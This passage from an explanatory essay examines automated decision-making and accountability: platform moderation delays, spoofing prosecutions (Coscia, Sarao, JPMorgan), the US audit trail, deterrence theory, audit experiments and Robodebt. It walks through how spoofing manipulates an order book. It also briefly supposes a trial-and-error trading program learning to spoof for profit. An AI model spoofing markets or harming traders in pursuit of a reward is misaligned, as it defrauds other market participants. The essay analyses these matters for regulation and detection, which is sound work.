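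Delay also hurts people whose posts the platform wrongly removes. An invitation to a protest has missed its audience if it comes back online after the protest, while a reference video that people search for all year loses much less of its audience. A suspension continues to do harm until the platform restores the account. Someone who earns €100 a day from their videos would lose €6,500 in 65 days, and restoring the account would not return the money.

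### The case for automation

Speed is one of the platforms' best arguments for letting software decide. Papaevangelou and Votta found that automated decisions generally took effect faster than manual ones. TikTok's decisions specific to France, which relied more on people, typically took effect more than 30 days after the user posted the content. A harmful post with a half-life of a few hours would have done nearly all its damage by then.

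Scale is another argument for automated moderation. Platforms label roughly 9 million decisions a day as fully automated, and checking each one for 30 seconds would take about 9,500 people working eight-hour shifts. TikTok had 5,827 moderators in 2023, the most of the eight platforms in Papaevangelou and Votta's study, and YouTube had 1,974. People checking automated decisions would see only what software had already restricted. Finding harmful posts without software would mean checking everything else too.

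Software is also less reliable when a post's meaning depends on context or the post is in a language with little training data. The Slovak group digiQ sent Appeals Centre Europe cases of hate speech, mostly in Slovak, that platforms' filters had missed or the platforms had not assessed. In cases where the Centre saw the content, it sided with digiQ 84 percent of the time. More automation of the same kind might not catch these posts, so platforms also need people who know the language.

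Automatic removal followed by appeal makes most sense for ordinary posts, where a quick reversal leaves little lasting harm. It is harder to defend for accounts that people rely on for income, but platforms could not have a person approve every suspension. More than three-quarters of the statements from Facebook and Instagram in the second half of 2025 concerned accounts, which is more than 960,000 a day. Many of these accounts were probably fake. Meta could reserve human approval for long-established accounts and those that earn money, and save the evidence for every suspension so that an outside body can check it.

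## Reconstructing trades to find manipulation

Victims of market manipulation seldom know that anything happened, unlike users who appeal the removal of a post. They get a slightly worse price than they should have, from a trader whose name they never learn. Regulators have to find the manipulation in records of orders and trades, and then show that it was deliberate.

### How spoofing works

Spoofing means misleading other traders by placing orders that one intends to cancel before they execute. Layering does this at several prices. Both exploit the order book, an exchange's list of orders that have not yet traded. Traders can see how much others want to buy or sell at each price, but usually not who placed the orders. Many trading programs treat a surplus of sell orders as a sign that the price is about to fall.

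Suppose a trader wants to buy 1,000 shares cheaply, and the order book looks like this:

| Price | Before | With the trader's orders |
|---|---|---|
| $10.04 | 4,000 for sale | 24,000 for sale |
| $10.03 | 4,000 for sale | 24,000 for sale |
| $10.02 | 3,000 for sale | 3,000 for sale |
| $10.01 | 3,000 wanted | 3,000 wanted |
| $10.00 | 4,000 wanted | 5,000 wanted |
| $9.99 | 4,000 wanted | 4,000 wanted |

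1. The trader places a genuine order to buy 1,000 shares at $10.00, a cent below the best current bid.
2. The trader then places two fake orders to sell 20,000 shares each, at $10.03 and $10.04. The book now shows 51,000 shares for sale and only 12,000 wanted.
3. Other traders' programs react. Some withdraw their bids at $10.01, and others hurry to sell at $10.00.
4. The trader buys 1,000 shares at $10.00.
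5. The trader cancels the 40,000 fake sell orders.

The trader can then do the same in reverse, with fake buy orders, and sell the shares at $10.02 for a profit of $20. A program can complete both halves in less than a second and repeat them all day. Whoever sold at $10.00 lost $10, because they could have sold at $10.01 a moment earlier.

The fake orders carry some risk for the trader. They are priced above the cheapest shares on offer, which buyers normally take first, but a sudden large purchase could fill the fake orders too, and the trader would accidentally sell 40,000 shares.

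### From one cancellation to a pattern

The US Congress banned spoofing in 2010 and defined it as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". The offence therefore depends on what the trader intended when placing the order. Honest traders also cancel most of their orders, because prices move and the orders no longer make sense. Michael Coscia, the first person convicted under the ban, argued that high-frequency traders cancel 98 percent of their orders.

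If honest traders cancel 98 percent of their orders and a spoofer cancels 99.5 percent of its fake orders, a single cancellation raises the odds that a trader is spoofing by only about 1.5 percent. Even 100 cancellations in a row would raise them less than fivefold. Investigators learn much more by comparing how a trader treats different kinds of orders.

*United States v. Michael Coscia* (2017), the federal appeals ruling in which the Seventh Circuit upheld Coscia's conviction, describes the evidence against him. For about ten weeks from August 2011, he used two programs he had commissioned to trade futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. In one example, he offered five copper contracts slightly above the market price, then placed large buy orders at three rising prices until somebody bought his five. He then bought five contracts back for less,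 with the help of fake orders to sell 184. All this took about two-thirds of a second. He placed more than 450,000 large orders in total and made $1.4 million, or about $3 per large order.

| Measure | Coscia's large orders | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Share filled on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) | 0.08% | 35.61% of his small orders |
| Share filled on the Intercontinental Exchange (ICE) | 0.5% | About 52% of his small orders |
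| Share open for more than a second | 0.57% | 65% of other high-frequency traders' large orders |

His average order was also about 16 times the size of his average trade. For other traders, the ratio ranged from 0.91 to 2.64.

On ICE, Coscia placed 24,814 large orders and 6,782 small ones. If both kinds had been equally likely to trade, with the same total number of fills, about 2,900 of the large orders would have traded, but only about 124 did. The gap could still be innocent, since orders at less attractive prices trade less often.

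Coscia's software made that explanation hard to believe. The programmer testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy". The program cancelled a large order after a short time, when the small order on the other side was filled, or as soon as part of the large order traded. The last condition is especially hard to explain, because someone who wants to sell 50 contracts should be pleased to sell the first ten.

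### Navinder Sarao's slower orders

Trading from London, Navinder Singh Sarao manipulated the CME's E-mini S&P 500 futures, which track an index of large American companies. He admitted the findings of the *Consent Order of Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2016), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois.

Sarao's layering program placed four to six very large sell orders, starting at least three or four price steps above the lowest offer. When the market moved, the program moved the orders with it, within half a second on average, so buyers rarely reached them. The program typically ran for seven minutes at a time, with orders worth about $129 million in total. Only 90 of its 19,888 orders traded even in part.

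A second program took advantage of the exchange's queue. The exchange fills orders at the same price first come, first served, but increasing an order sends it to the back. When others placed orders behind Sarao's, the program added one contract to his order, which moved it behind theirs.

A surveillance rule that flagged large orders cancelled within a second would have caught Coscia but could easily have missed Sarao, whose orders sometimes stayed in the book for minutes. Checking fill rates would have identified both traders. In 2009 Sarao asked a programmer to let him vary the size of his orders, because others would notice if he kept using the same size. Like Coscia, he wanted his orders cancelled once a small part had traded. He complained that buyers kept trading against his fake orders and costing him money.

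Sarao used the layering program for more than four hours on 6 May 2010, the day of the flash crash. Its orders made up 20 to 29 percent of the sell side of the order book, according to *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), an announcement by the US futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. He cancelled the orders at 2:40 p.m. New York time, the start of the period for which exchanges later cancelled share trades.

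Sarao admitted contributing to the order imbalance that day, but how much he contributed to the crash is disputed. The SEC first blamed a mutual fund's large sell order, an explanation the CME contested (Fortune, 2016).

Sarao continued until 17 April 2015, when the CFTC filed its complaint. He traded on more than 800 days in those five years, and his layering program made at least $9.7 million, or very roughly $12,000 per day he traded. By comparison, Knight Capital lost $12,000 in less than a tenth of a second. Manipulation that takes a little money from many people doesn't cause an emergency, so it can continue for years before anybody stops it.

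### JPMorgan's ignored warnings

From 2008 to 2016, traders at JPMorgan placed hundreds of thousands of spoof orders in futures on precious metals and US government debt. The heads of both trading desks took part, according to the CFTC (2020). Schoenberg and Robinson (2020), in *JP Morgan will pay record settlement to resolve ‘spoofing’ case*, put the number of traders at 15.

The bank failed to investigate properly or stop the traders, even though its own surveillance system generated alerts, the CME and the CFTC made inquiries, and one of its traders reported misconduct. Early in the CFTC's investigation, some of the bank's responses to requests misled the investigators, though the CFTC credited it with significant cooperation later.

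In September 2020 JPMorgan agreed to pay $920.2 million, the largest sum the CFTC had ever imposed. The Department of Justice agreed to defer prosecution of the bank on wire fraud charges.

| Case | Conduct | Charges | Sanction | Years from first conduct to sanction | Years from last conduct to sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coscia | August to October 2011 | October 2014 (criminal) | Three years in prison, 2016 | About 5 | About 5 |
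| Sarao | April 2010 to April 2015 | April 2015 | $38.6 million, November 2016 | 6.6 | 1.6 |
| Sarao | As above | As above | A year of home detention, January 2020 | 9.8 | 4.8 |
| JPMorgan | 2008 to 2016 | 2019 (individual traders) | $920.2 million, September 2020 | About 12 | About 4 |

Coscia had already settled with regulators for about $4.5 million and a one-year trading ban, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb (2017). Sarao had spent four months in a London jail after his arrest. Prosecutors asked the judge to spare him more time in prison because of his "extraordinary cooperation", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

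Sarao also helped investigators improve detection by showing them recordings of his trading and teaching them how to spot cheats in the order book. BloombergQuint's *Flash Crash Trader’s 10-Year Spoofing Saga Gets Hollywood Ending* reported that the government then reprogrammed its detection software, and that it had charged more than a dozen people with spoofing since his arrest.

### What investigators need to see

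A list of completed trades is not enough to detect spoofing. In the example above, it would show that someone bought 1,000 shares at $10.00, but not the 40,000 shares of fake orders that brought the price down. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) explains that an older system that US regulators use to request data from brokers covers only executed trades, so investigators have to look elsewhere for orders, changes and cancellations.

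Investigators also need synchronized clocks. Coscia completed a cycle in two-thirds of a second. If his genuine order had been at one exchange and his fake orders at another whose clock was a second slow, he would have appeared to cancel the fake orders before the genuine one traded, even though he cancelled them afterwards. Finally, investigators must know which orders belong to the same person, because a trader can send the genuine order through one broker and the fake ones through another.

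The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) collects this information for US shares and listed options. The SEC ordered the exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, to create it in 2012, and they finished it in July 2024. Brokers and exchanges report when they receive, route, change, cancel or execute an order. The CAT links these reports into a history of each order and uses an anonymous number to link one customer's orders across brokers.

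Since 2025 the CAT has had until 8 a.m. on the fifth day after a trade to complete the histories, according to Katten's *Declawing The CAT* (2025), though regulators can ask for earlier versions. The CAT is a tool for investigating manipulation rather than interrupting it, and a five-day delay matters little in a case that takes five years.

The CAT also does not cover futures, so it would not have recorded the orders in the cases above. If someone placed fake orders in index futures to move the price of shares, the CAT would record their share trades but not the fake orders.

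### The fight over the audit trail

In 2016 the SEC estimated that the CAT would cost about $55.8 million a year to run. The budget for 2025 was over $248 million. The designers had expected about 14.6 trillion records a year, but in 2024 the CAT received 154 trillion. By these figures, a million records cost about $1.60, compared with the $3.80 implied by the original estimate. The total rose because traders sent far more orders than the designers had expected.

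SIFMA's *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT* blames flaws in funding and governance. SIFMA, a brokers' association, has an interest in lower fees, but the rapid savings since then suggest that the system cost more than it had to. The CAT's 2026 budget is about $156 million, although some of the savings came from dropping functions.

One of these cuts could hurt investigations. In March 2026 the SEC allowed the CAT to delete all data more than three years old, according to the SEC press release *SEC Approves Amendment to NMS Plan to Further Reduce the Costs* (Newsfile, 2026). If the same limit had applied to futures, Sarao's orders from the day of the flash crash would have been gone two years before his arrest. The data on all of JPMorgan's spoof orders would have passed the limit by the time the bank settled. Investigators can copy data once they open a case, but not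 for manipulation that nobody has noticed.

Brokers and exchanges also disagree about who should pay for the CAT. In July 2025 a federal appeals court threw out a funding model that let exchanges pass their costs on to brokers, mainly because the SEC had not justified it well enough. FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model* describes the replacement, which splits the CAT's cost for each trade evenly among the exchange, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker. Opponents challenged it in court in March 2026. A separate lawsuit disputes the SEC's authority to require the CAT at all.

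Critics also objected to a government database of everyone's trades. In January 2026 the SEC permanently ended the collection of names, addresses and similar details. Investigators can still follow an anonymous customer's orders across the market and ask the brokers for a name if the pattern looks suspicious. This seems a sensible compromise, because finding a pattern requires knowing that the same person placed two orders, but not who that person is.

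On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to take control of the CAT and pay its costs of running it with money from Congress. Brokers and exchanges would keep reporting substantially the same information, according to Newsfile's *SEC Issues Proposal to Restructure the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026). The National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in* reports that the proposal would also extend some clock synchronization rules to the exchanges for the first time and require firms to keep their own records for at least three years. The public has 60 days to comment after official publication. While the SEC was still considering these changes, Accounting Today reported that they were unlikely before late 2027, so the present system will probably continue for some time.

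### Why better data still produces false alerts

Even with complete records, a fairly accurate program will flag mostly honest people if offenders are rare, as happens in money-laundering monitoring. An honest trader may set off an alert by placing large orders away from the current price and cancelling them when the market moves.

Machine learning could help by combining measures such as fill rates, order lifetimes and cancellations, but a model needs confirmed examples to learn from. Courts and regulators confirm few cases, often many years after the trades. The labels are also selective, because investigators seldom establish the truth about traders whom no one flagged. A model trained only on cases like Coscia's might learn that spoofers cancel within a second and miss those who, like Sarao, leave their orders open longer.

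JPMorgan's case also shows that accurate alerts can be useless if they are ignored. The bank ignored surveillance alerts that flagged some of the misconduct, and a better model would have made little difference if the bank had ignored that model's alerts too.

### Who got their money back

About a third of JPMorgan's settlement, $311.7 million, was restitution, which is money for those harmed. The rest was a $436.4 million penalty and $172 million in disgorgement, the surrender of illegal profits. The CFTC did not say in its announcement who would receive the restitution. Sarao's $38.6 million consisted of a $25.7 million penalty and $12.9 million in disgorgement.

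In Coscia's case, even calculating the losses was impractical. One trading firm testified that it lost $480 in 400 milliseconds, another that it lost $10,000 in an hour, and a third that it probably lost "low hundreds of thousands of dollars". But Coscia had made thousands of anonymous trades with countless others on several exchanges. The Seventh Circuit accepted that tracing them all would have overwhelmed the prosecution, and allowed the trial judge to use Coscia's profit as an estimate of the losses when sentencing him.

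The same difficulty helps explain why nobody undid the trades. Cancelling even a recent trade can hurt the other side, as it could have hurt Knight's trading partners. Cancelling one of Coscia's copper trades after five years would also have disrupted a long chain of trades that followed it, and would have compensated only the people who traded directly with him. A fake order moves the price for everyone, so other sellers lost money to honest buyers. Paying victims from a settlement leaves the later trades in place, but someone still has to work out who lost and how much.

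### Whether the ban is too vague

Coscia argued that the ban was unconstitutionally vague. Congress had put the word "spoofing" in quotation marks and referred to conduct "commonly known to the trade" by that name, but the trade had no agreed definition, and the CFTC had not issued a rule defining it. He said that because nearly all fast orders are canceled, nothing tangible separated his intent from that of other traders. A vague ban could lead honest traders who fear prosecution to place fewer or smaller orders, which would make it harder for everyone else to trade.

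The Seventh Circuit rejected this. It held that the words in brackets after "spoofing" define the offence, and that prosecutors must prove the trader intended to cancel the order when placing it. Coscia's own conduct was so clearly illegal that he could not challenge the law by pointing to its possible effect on someone else. The court also distinguished spoofing from ordinary conditional orders. A trader who places a stop-loss order, for example, instructs a broker to sell if the price falls to a certain level and wants the sale to go through when it does, but Coscia had designed his large orders to avoid trading.

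This settles cases like Coscia's, but it is less helpful in the case of a trader who places a large order mainly to see how the market reacts and would accept a trade if one came. The order book looks the same whether that trader planned to cancel or changed their mind. In Coscia's and Sarao's cases, prosecutors and regulators also had the instructions the men gave their programmers. Without such evidence, they must rely more on statistical patterns, and they are more likely to accuse an honest trader or miss a careful spoofer.

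## Punishing the operator when the decision cannot be undone

Nobody could undo the spoofers' trades, so the authorities punished the traders. Sending Coscia to prison did little for the people who had lost money to him. Such punishment is useful mainly if it deters other traders from spoofing and, more generally, if the prospect of being punished for harm makes operators of fast systems take more care.

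### When misconduct stops paying

The standard theory of deterrence comes from the economist Gary Becker. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, argued that a theory of crime needs no special account of criminals' psychology and can treat crime like any other choice. Offenders compare what they stand to gain with what they expect to lose. If p is the probability of detection and punishment, S the sanction and G the gain, misconduct stops paying when

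p × S > G

Suppose a trader can make $10,000 by spoofing and has a 5 percent chance of getting caught. To deter the trader, the sanction, including any profit returned, must exceed $10,000 ÷ 0.05, or $200,000. If the sanction comes five years later and the trader discounts future losses at 10 percent a year, it must exceed $200,000 × 1.1⁵, or about $322,000.

| Chance of punishment | Sanction needed at once | After 5 years | After 10 years |
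|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $20,000 | $32,000 | $52,000 |
| 5% | $200,000 | $322,000 | $519,000 |
| 1% | $1 million | $1.6 million | $2.6 million |

JPMorgan's $920 million settlement was about 5.3 times the $172 million in illegal profits it surrendered. Even ignoring the delay, a sanction of that proportion would deter only a bank that thought its chance of getting caught was above about 19 percent.

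Raising a fine costs the government almost nothing, while raising the chance of detection means hiring investigators. By the formula, a government could therefore save money by catching very few offenders and fining those few ruinous amounts. But courts and regulators also punish some innocent people. If an honest trader has a 1 percent chance of punishment and a spoofer has a 5 percent chance, honesty lowers the risk by only 4 percentage points, so the sanction must exceed $250,000 to deter spoofing. Every honest trader then faces an expected loss of more than $2,500.

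CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How to Tackle Spoofing Through Market Design* (2024) suggests another option: exchanges could make spoofing less profitable through better surveillance and faster systems. It also warns that small changes to a market's rules can have large side effects.

### Operators the threat cannot reach

A trader with only $50,000 to lose has no more reason to fear a $200,000 fine than a $50,000 one. At a 5 percent chance of punishment, the expected loss is $2,500, a quarter of the $10,000 gain. To deter this trader with fines alone, the authorities would have to raise the chance of punishment above 20 percent. Prison can deter people who have no money. Governments can also require operators to hold capital or insurance before they start, and an insurer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to inspect the operator's software.

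If nobody can trace an account to a person, p is close to zero and no sanction is large enough to deter. Lawmakers can then put the duty on an identifiable firm that can prevent some of the harm. American brokers must block certain dangerous orders from their customers, and British banks must refund most scam victims even though somebody else committed the fraud.

Errors are harder to fit into Becker's condition, because the operator gains nothing from them. Knight had already lost $460 million, and a firm that did not fear such a loss would hardly have feared the $12 million penalty. But an earlier choice often makes an error possible. Knight saved a little money and time by not having a second technician check the servers, and the threat of punishment can influence that kind of choice. The threat works only if the people choosing consider that an accident could happen. Knight's compliance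 staff had not considered it, so a larger fine would hardly have worried them.

### Why the law punishes the operator and not the program

A court order to delete a trading program would not stop its owner from commissioning another one the next day. The threat of punishment deters only someone who can foresee it, has something to lose and can change course. For a trading program, that is usually the person or firm that orders it, sets its limits and keeps the profits. Coscia's programmer testified that Coscia had given him detailed guidance, according to JD Supra's *Prosecutors Record First-Ever Conviction for 'Spoofing'*.

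Responsibility is less clear when nobody designed the misconduct. A program that learns by trial and error, with profit as its reward, might learn to make money by placing large orders and cancelling them. *Learning Not to Spoof* (2023) points out that the American ban requires an intent to cancel, and that under the CFTC's guidance reckless trading is not spoofing. The operator of such a program might therefore not have broken the ban. British civil cases depend on the effect of the orders, whatever the trader intended, according to the National Law Review. An operator there has more reason to find out what a program has learned before letting it trade.

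The threat of punishment can change a system's design. Before release, an operator can run the program on recorded market data to check whether its profits depend on orders it cancels. The operator can also add hard limits that stop the program when it behaves unusually, and name a manager who must approve each new version.

Operators have mixed motives about keeping logs, because logs that help engineers find a fault can also help prosecutors prove an offence. Suppose good logs raise a dishonest operator's chance of a $200,000 sanction from 5 to 50 percent. The operator's expected loss then rises from $10,000 to $100,000, so not keeping logs saves an expected $90,000. A separate penalty of more than $90,000 for missing logs removes that advantage, as long as inspectors reliably notice when logs are missing, which is much easier than proving what a trader intended.

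### Paying for every harm or only for carelessness

Under strict liability, an operator pays for the harm its system causes no matter how careful the operator was, while under negligence it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care.

Suppose a trading firm's software has a 1 percent chance each year of an accident that costs other people $10 million. An automatic limit would halve that chance and cost $40,000 a year. It would prevent $50,000 of expected harm, so the firm should install it. Whether the firm has a reason to do so depends on the rule and on how much it can pay:

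| Rule | Most the firm can pay | Expected payout without the limit | With the limit | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $10 million | $100,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Strict liability | $5 million | $50,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Negligence | $5 million | $50,000 | $0 | $50,000 |

Under strict liability, the richer firm installs the limit but the poorer firm does not, because the limit would save the poorer firm less than $40,000. A negligence rule gives the poorer firm a stronger motive to install the limit, because doing so frees it from liability altogether if courts regard the limit as reasonable care.

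Under a negligence rule, a court has to know which precautions were reasonable, but with new software, often nobody outside the firm knows what it could have tested or what a test would have cost. If a marketplace wrongly suspends a seller's account, the seller has little chance of proving that the engineers were careless. Strict liability avoids this problem because the firm itself weighs the cost of precautions against the harm it would have to pay for. It also gives the firm a reason to automate fewer decisions if even careful automation does too much harm.

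Britain's scam refund rules resemble strict liability, because a bank usually has to pay even if its checks were good. The American Market Access Rule is closer to a negligence standard. The SEC punished Knight for inadequate controls, and a firm with good controls could suffer the same losses without breaking the rule.

Both kinds of liability deter too little if many victims never complain. If a wrongful suspension costs a seller $500 and only one seller in five complains, paying each complainant $500 costs the marketplace an average of $100 per mistake. To bear the full cost, the marketplace would have to pay each complainant $2,500, which is the harm divided by the probability of a complaint. Ordinary compensation stops at $500, so a fine would have to make up the other $2,000.

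### What happened when audits became certain

Becker's condition implies that people behave better when detection becomes more likely. Olken's *Monitoring Corruption* (2007) tested this in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to surface a dirt road with public money, typically about $8,800. Each village normally had a 4 percent chance of a government audit. In a randomly chosen group of subdistricts, villages learned before construction began that auditors would certainly come and read out their findings at a public meeting.

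To measure how much money went missing, Olken's engineers dug ten holes at random points in each finished road and worked out how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. They combined this with local prices and wages to estimate what the road had cost, then compared the estimate with the village's accounts. They also built four short test roads to find out how much material disappears when nobody steals any.

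In villages with the normal chance of an audit, 27.7 percent of the reported spending on the main road items was missing, compared with 19.2 percent in villages that expected an audit. The difference of 8.5 percentage points falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance, and estimates from other versions of the analysis range from 4.8 to 9.1 points. Olken concludes that the effect was about eight points.

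Most of the villages had not yet been audited when the engineers arrived, and the audited ones did not do significantly better. This suggests that the threat of an audit reduced the losses, rather than the audit itself. An audit plan that nobody announced would probably have changed little.

The chance of an audit rose 25-fold, but missing spending fell by only about 30 percent, probably mainly because the chance of punishment rose much less than the chance of an audit. Auditors reported problems in 90 percent of the villages, but most were breaches of procedure, such as missing receipts, which look suspicious without proving theft. Village officials were rarely prosecuted, so they mainly had to fear embarrassment and the voters. Among villages that expected an audit, missing spending fell to about 6 percent where the village head faced an election within two years.

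Officials in villages that expected an audit also gave more project jobs to their relatives, which the auditors did not check. An operator could respond to audits in the same way. If auditors examine the payments that a bank declines but not those it delays, the bank can improve its audit results by delaying more payments.

### Records that the operator does not control

*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) describes a much larger experiment by Danish tax officials, who selected more than 40,000 taxpayers, thoroughly audited a random half and left the rest alone. The next year they sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups. Audited taxpayers reported more income the following year. The letters also raised reported income, and raised it more when they gave a higher probability of an audit.

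An independent record of the income mattered far more. According to the working-paper version of *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, taxpayers evaded tax on 0.3 percent of the income that third parties, such as employers, reported to the authorities, and on 37 percent of the income that only they reported themselves. This self-reported income was 5 percent of the total but accounted for nearly 90 percent of the evasion. The type of income was not randomly assigned, so differences between the people who earn each type may explain part of the gap, but it is too large to dismiss.

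An exchange keeps its own record of a trader's orders, so an auditor can check them without the trader's help. A platform, however, may hold the only evidence that a post it removed broke the rules. If it had to deposit a copy with an outside body when it removed the post, an auditor could review the decision later without the platform's cooperation.

### Auditors who depend on the firms they audit

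An independent record is of little use if the auditor has a reason to ignore it. In the Indian state of Gujarat, heavily polluting factories must submit a yearly audit of their emissions, and they used to choose and pay the auditors themselves. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that an audit often cost less than taking the measurements would have, which suggests that some auditors never took them.

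The researchers worked with the state regulator on a two-year experiment covering all 473 factories in two industrial regions that had to submit such audits. Half the factories kept the old system. For the other half, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned the auditors at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the measurements.
- A separate agency made surprise visits to repeat a random 20 percent of each auditor's readings.
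- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, 29 percent of audits falsely reported that pollution was within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they looked plausible. The new system reduced false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. The same auditors reported more honestly under the new system than under the old one, so the improvement did not come from hiring better people.

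The factories under the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest factories cut their pollution most. They risked the harshest penalties, which the regulator kept for readings far above the limit.

Duflo and colleagues introduced all four changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Auditors already needed a new certificate every two years and could lose it for false reports, but these safeguards had not been enough. An auditor of trading software or content moderation has the same conflict of interest if the operator can replace it after a bad report. A regulator could assign the auditor, pay it from a fund that all operators contribute to, and repeat some of its tests. Repeating tests would be easier for software than for a factory, because a second auditor can run the same version on the same data, whereas a factory's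 emissions change from week to week.

### Whether spoofing fell after the prosecutions

The evidence on spoofing is much weaker than the evidence from these experiments, because nobody can count the spoofers who escaped notice. *Learning Not to Spoof* reports that the CFTC filed and resolved 16 spoofing cases in 2020, but the number of cases is a poor measure of spoofing because it can rise with more spoofing, better detection or both.

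The clearest measured fall in layering alerts followed a warning system that FINRA introduced in 2016, when it began sending brokers monthly report cards on possible spoofing and layering in the orders they handled. A broker sees only its own customers' orders, while FINRA can compare orders across firms and exchanges. Lynch (2017) reported in *Wall Street regulator detects fewer signals of illegal 'layering'* that FINRA's layering alerts had since fallen by 68 percent.

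Prosecutions may have contributed, because Coscia's conviction came only months before the first report cards. Some traders may also have learned to avoid setting off the alerts. But the report cards alone could plausibly have had a large effect, since a broker who receives a warning can question or drop a customer long before a court reaches a verdict. FINRA suspended the report cards from July 2021 while it explored improvements, according to its *Cross-Market Supervision Report Cards*.

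### Blaming the person nearest the machine

Punishment can also fall on someone who had no power to prevent the harm. Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver, because the blame they absorb protects the firm that built the system. One of Elish's examples is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, in which the autopilot disconnected and pilots who were used to automation suddenly had to fly by hand.

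At Knight, the obvious person to blame was the technician who missed one of the eight servers. Suppose a technician makes such a mistake in one installation out of 100, and fear of dismissal halves this to one in 200. Having a second technician who catches 99 percent of mistakes would reduce the rate from one in 100 to one in 10,000, but only a manager can order the second check. The threat of dismissal may even do harm, because a technician who expects to be fired for a mistake may hesitate to report it while the system is still trading.

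Junior staff can still deserve some of the blame. JPMorgan's traders spoofed deliberately, and a Citigroup trader dismissed warnings without reading them all. But Citigroup's trader could not have given the London desk the $4 billion limit that New York already had.

Britain's Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since 2016, is meant to match responsibility with power. A bank must state in writing which senior manager is responsible for each important part of its business. If the bank breaks a rule in one of those parts, regulators can punish that part's manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority used the regime to fine the former chief information officer of TSB, a bank whose move to a new computer system in 2018 went badly wrong.

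A named manager cannot easily blame a program or another department. A signature alone does much less to prevent such excuses, as with the vague certificate that Knight's chief executive signed.

The reasonable-steps test applies a negligence standard to an individual, and it has the same weakness as other negligence tests. A manager can prepare for it by collecting emails and committee minutes that show concern, without making the system any safer. Regulators therefore need to look at what the manager changed as well as the written record.

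These rules can also create a crumple zone higher up if a firm names someone without the authority to fund a safeguard, delay a release or switch a system off. The compliance officer at TD Bank who had not read her reports closely was clearly at fault, but senior executives had imposed the flat budgets that discouraged new monitoring. If only she had been punished, they could have imposed the same budgets on her successor.

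## Errors found years too late: Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

A regulator can fine a bank for careless automation, but people wronged by a government department usually have to rely on internal reviews, tribunals, courts and ombudsmen. Australia and the Netherlands had all of these when their governments demanded large repayments from people who owed little or nothing. Warnings came early in both countries, and in Australia hundreds of people won their cases, but the demands continued for years.

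### How averaging created debts that never existed

Australians on benefits who work must report their income for each fortnight, because it affects how much they receive. The tax office's records, which come from employers, often show only a total for a longer period. From 2015, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt, the Department of Human Services divided that total evenly over the fortnights in the period and assumed the person had earned that average in each. If the average was higher than the income the person had reported, the department's computers flagged a presumed overpayment.

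Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and spends the other 13 fortnights on a benefit with no earnings. The year's income is A$26,000, so averaging assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight, including the 13 for which the person truthfully reported no earnings. If the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 (simplified figures), the system calculates that the person should have received only A$50 a fortnight. Over the half-year, the calculated debt is A$5,850. The department also charged a 10 percent "recovery fee", which brings the bill to A$6,435 for a person who owes nothing.

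Averaging is accurate for someone who earns the same amount all year, but few people on benefits do. Recipients of Newstart, the main unemployment payment, and Youth Allowance made up 75 percent of those affected. According to The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, only 20 to 40 percent of people on these two benefits had any earnings while receiving them. If the rest had worked at another time of year, spreading their wages evenly across the year was bound to misstate their income.

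Before Robodebt, the department already compared its records with the tax office's. Justice Kyrou (2024), in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, describes how officers picked out the cases most likely to involve an overpayment, then often asked the recipient and the employer for more information. Under Robodebt they stopped doing this. The department sent the recipient an income figure, which the recipient had to disprove. If the recipient didn't reply, or the department found the explanation unsatisfactory, it raised a debt.

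This change in the burden of proof did as much harm as the arithmetic. The debts went back to the 2010–11 financial year, so someone who got a letter in 2016 might have needed payslips from a casual job six years earlier. The department could have asked the employer for them, but it left that to people who often had less time, money and legal knowledge than it did.

According to Justice Beach (2026) in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people between about July 2015 and November 2019, an average of roughly A$4,100 each. It collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, partly by reducing their benefits and taking their tax refunds.

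### From the first legal warning to the halt

The department's own lawyers advised in December 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging was inconsistent with the law, which required using the income a person actually received each fortnight. In February 2015 the social services minister, Scott Morrison, signed a document that mentioned that new legislation might be needed. But the proposal that went to Cabinet did not disclose the plan to use averaging or any legal obstacle to it, and a royal commission later found the proposal misleading, according to LSJ, an Australian legal magazine.

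The scheme started as a pilot in 2015 and moved online in September 2016. By the end of that year it faced heavy public criticism. The minister for human services, Alan Tudge, responded on television by warning people who owed money, "We will find you, we will track you down". The royal commission concluded that Robodebt's "unfairness, probable illegality and cruelty" had become apparent by the beginning of 2017.

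If the government had stopped Robodebt in early 2017, about 81 percent of the reviews would never have happened. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) cites 220,439 reviews of recipients before 2017 and 928,751 afterwards. Not every review led to a debt, but the scheme added an average of about A$34 million in unlawful claims each month over its life.

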